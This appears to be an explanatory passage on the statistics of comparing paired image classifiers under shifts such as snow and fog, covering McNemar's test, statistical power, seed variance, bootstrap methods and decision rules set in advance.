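Suppose the engineers test both pairs on 5,000 snowy signs and find 200 joint failures for the ordinary pair and 150 for the complementary one. The statistical significance of this difference depends on how many signs were joint failures for only one of the pairs.

| | Complementary pair fails together | Complementary pair does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair fails together | 80 | 120 | 200 |
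| Ordinary pair does not | 70 | 4,730 | 4,800 |
| Total | 150 | 4,850 | 5,000 |

The complementary pair removes 120 joint failures and adds 70. McNemar's test uses only these two numbers. If the pairs were equally likely to fail, each of the 190 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, so

z = (120 − 70) / √(120 + 70) = 3.6.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 10,000. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses a slightly more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference, which barely changes the result here. If we ignored the pairing and compared 200 with 150 as if they came from separate sets of signs, z would be only 2.7.

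With 500 signs and the same proportions, 12 joint failures would disappear and 7 would appear, and z would be about 1.1. The usual approximation is rough when so few inputs change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses an exact binomial version of the test when there are fewer than 25 changes. That version gives a p-value of 0.36 for 12 and 7. This result would not show that upweighting failed, because a test on 500 signs would detect a real effect of this size only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five, a common minimum standard, would take about 3,000 signs.

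The required number also depends on how similar the two pairs are, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains for comparisons between single classifiers. If the complementary pair had removed 60 joint failures and added 10, the totals would still be 200 and 150, but z would be 6.0.

Both pairs contain the same primary model, so they can fail jointly only on signs that this model misreads. The test therefore compares the second model in each pair only on those signs, and the thousands of signs that the primary model reads correctly do not affect z. If the primary model works well in snow, the engineers will need many more photographs to find enough failures.

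The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 5,000 images are video frames showing only 250 signs, a model will usually get the same result on neighbouring frames, and z will be too large. The engineers could use one frame per sign or resample whole signs in a bootstrap.

If people mislabel 50 of the snowy signs (1%) in a two-class task, two accurate classifiers will appear to fail together on most of them. Such errors will mostly affect both pairs equally, so they inflate each pair's joint failure rate more than the difference between the two rates.

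### Repeating the training

McNemar's test can show that one particular pair fails together less often than another. That may be enough for an engineer who plans to use that pair under the conditions tested. But a large z does not show that error upweighting will help the next time someone trains a pair, because the result also depends on the training examples and on random choices during training. Dietterich notes that the test measures neither source of variation and recommends it mainly for methods that are impractical to run more than once.

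Variation between training runs can be larger than the uncertainty from the test inputs. On a 1,000-question benchmark, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that it was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. The paper had previously attributed any score difference between two training recipes to the recipes, without checking how much the same recipe's score changed with a new seed.

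Scores can vary more between random seeds when the test data differ more from the training data, as *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found for methods that estimate a language model's uncertainty. For one method, averaging over three datasets reduced the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05. A test of snow should therefore include several separate collections of snowy photographs.

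The models that do best on familiar inputs may not do best when the inputs change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data. The models used different but closely related genetic markers and were about equally accurate for British patients. Their ranking on British patients had a correlation of only 0.14 with their ranking on other patients.

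The set of failures used for upweighting is also a random sample. If the engineers had photographed different streets, they would have collected different failures. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) examined this kind of variation in repairs to an AI agent's behaviour that used corrective training data. Across three independently drawn batches of data, with eight seeds each, seeds accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The batch mattered most where the repair only just worked. In ten runs on the hardest case, the success rate appeared to cluster near 9% in four runs and near 80% in the other six, so a single run could have suggested either complete failure or considerable success.

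To make a claim about error upweighting in general, the engineers should repeat every step: train a new primary model, collect a new set of failures and train new second models. Each repetition gives one difference between the complementary and ordinary pairs' joint failures. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) and *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) both recommend using the same seeds and data for the two methods in each repetition. If X and Y are the two pairs' joint failure rates, then

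Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

A primary model that struggles in snow will tend to raise both rates, which makes the covariance positive and the difference more precise.

Three or four repetitions are rarely enough. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that even if four runs all favour the same method, a two-sided sign test can't reach the 5% significance level. If each method were equally likely to win a run, all four runs would favour the same one 12.5% of the time. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six runs that all agree, which would happen by chance 3.1% of the time.

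Suppose the complementary pair averages 50 fewer joint failures per 5,000 signs, with a standard deviation of 60 between repetitions. With five repetitions, the 95% interval runs from about 25 more joint failures to 125 fewer. With ten, it runs from about 7 to 93 fewer.

These intervals treat the test signs as fixed. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which covers uncertainty from both the training runs and the test inputs. It repeatedly draws both at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average difference each time. Sellam and colleagues designed it for 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, but it can also handle pairs of models if the two models from each repetition are drawn together.

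### What totals hide

The engineers should save every model's answer and confidence for every sign, because the same totals can have very different causes. The 5,000 signs might include both snow and fog, with the changes divided as follows:

| | Ordinary pair's joint failures | Removed | Added | Complementary pair's joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 130 | 110 | 10 | 30 |
| Fog | 70 | 10 | 60 | 120 |
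| Total | 200 | 120 | 70 | 150 |

The pooled test still favours the complementary pair, with a z of 3.6, although the pair's joint failures in fog have risen by 50. Joint failures have relocated to fog, and the statistically significant total does not show this.

The records also show how many joint failures the car could detect because the two models' wrong answers differ. If the wrong answers match in 100 of the ordinary pair's 200 joint failures and in 130 of the complementary pair's 150, the complementary pair has 25% fewer joint failures but 30% more undetectable ones.

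Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, compare one model's answers to clean and altered versions of the same images. They sort each image into one of five groups: right both times, newly wrong, newly right, wrong with the same answer, or wrong with a different answer. If the engineers photographed the same signs in dry and snowy weather, they could use similar records to separate joint failures caused by snow from those that also occur in dry weather.

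Even complete counts of right and wrong answers can miss how a system's handling of a particular image changed. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a model classifies two clean images correctly, with confidences of 90% and 60%. After the images change, one answer is right with 60% confidence and the other is wrong with 80%. A system that accepts answers with at least 80% confidence would accept the wrong one. If the wrong answer is for the first image, the system previously accepted a correct answer for that image. If it is for the second, the system previously rejected a correct answer. The counts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the records for each image.

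Wei and colleagues also used such records to find failures efficiently. They ranked images by how confident a model remained in the correct label after artificial corruption, then checked the ranking against existing photographs of the same images displayed on a screen. Under mild conditions, the fifth of the images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on average. Engineers could use this approach to discover new kinds of joint failure, but not to estimate how common they are, because models would fail more often on the selected images than on typical ones.

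### Deciding in advance

Before the test, the engineers should choose the smallest change in joint failures, relative to the ordinary pair, that would matter for the car, such as half a percentage point, or 25 joint failures in 5,000. In the table below, joint failures "fall" or "rise" only if the whole 95% interval for that change lies more than half a point below or above zero. They are "unchanged" only if the whole interval lies within half a point of zero.

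| Joint failures | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fall under every unseen shift, and by more than with either weighted control | Reduction from complementary training |
| Fall under every unseen shift, but a weighted control does equally well | Reduction that does not depend on this primary model's failures |
| Fall on familiar inputs and are unchanged under every unseen shift | No transfer |
| Fall on at least one kind of input and rise on another | Relocation |
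| Fall under some unseen shifts and are unchanged under the rest | Reduction only for the shifts where they fell |
| Any other result | Inconclusive |

If joint failures fall, the test should also show that the second models have similar error rates on familiar inputs, or compare the two cars when both slow down equally often. Without either, the engineers can claim that joint failures fell, but not that the system is better.

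By these rules, the earlier example with ten repetitions is inconclusive because its interval includes reductions smaller than 25. About 25 repetitions would narrow the interval enough, before allowing for uncertainty from the test signs. Each repetition needs four models (a primary, a complementary, an ordinary and a randomly weighted one), so the test would require training 100 networks, not counting the search for settings. This is practical for small image classifiers but may not be for a large language model. The BERT models in Sellam and colleagues' study are small by current standards, yet each took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips.

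Testing many shifts for relocation also raises the chance of a false alarm. If upweighting had no effect under any of six independent shifts, there would still be a more than 25% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. Requiring a change of more than half a point lowers that risk, and the engineers can reduce it further by using wider intervals or repeating the test on new photographs of the condition that appeared to get worse.

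No finite set of shifts can establish that a complementary pair will fail together less often under every new condition. Suppose the engineers could draw ten shifts at random from all those the car will meet, and joint failures fell under every one. At the 95% confidence level, up to 26% of the remaining shifts could still show no reduction. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 randomly drawn shifts, with joint failures falling under all of them. In practice, the engineers will choose conditions they can imagine and photograph, so even these limits would not apply to a condition nobody had considered.

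A theoretical result in *Underspecification Presents Challenges* shows that, in a simplified kind of neural network, each network has its own small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but barely affects another network with the same accuracy on familiar inputs. A test without that shift would miss the weakness. A partner could protect against the shift if it harmed only one of the two models. However, the analysis covers independently drawn networks, not a second network trained on the first one's failures, and it does not consider shifts chosen to harm both.
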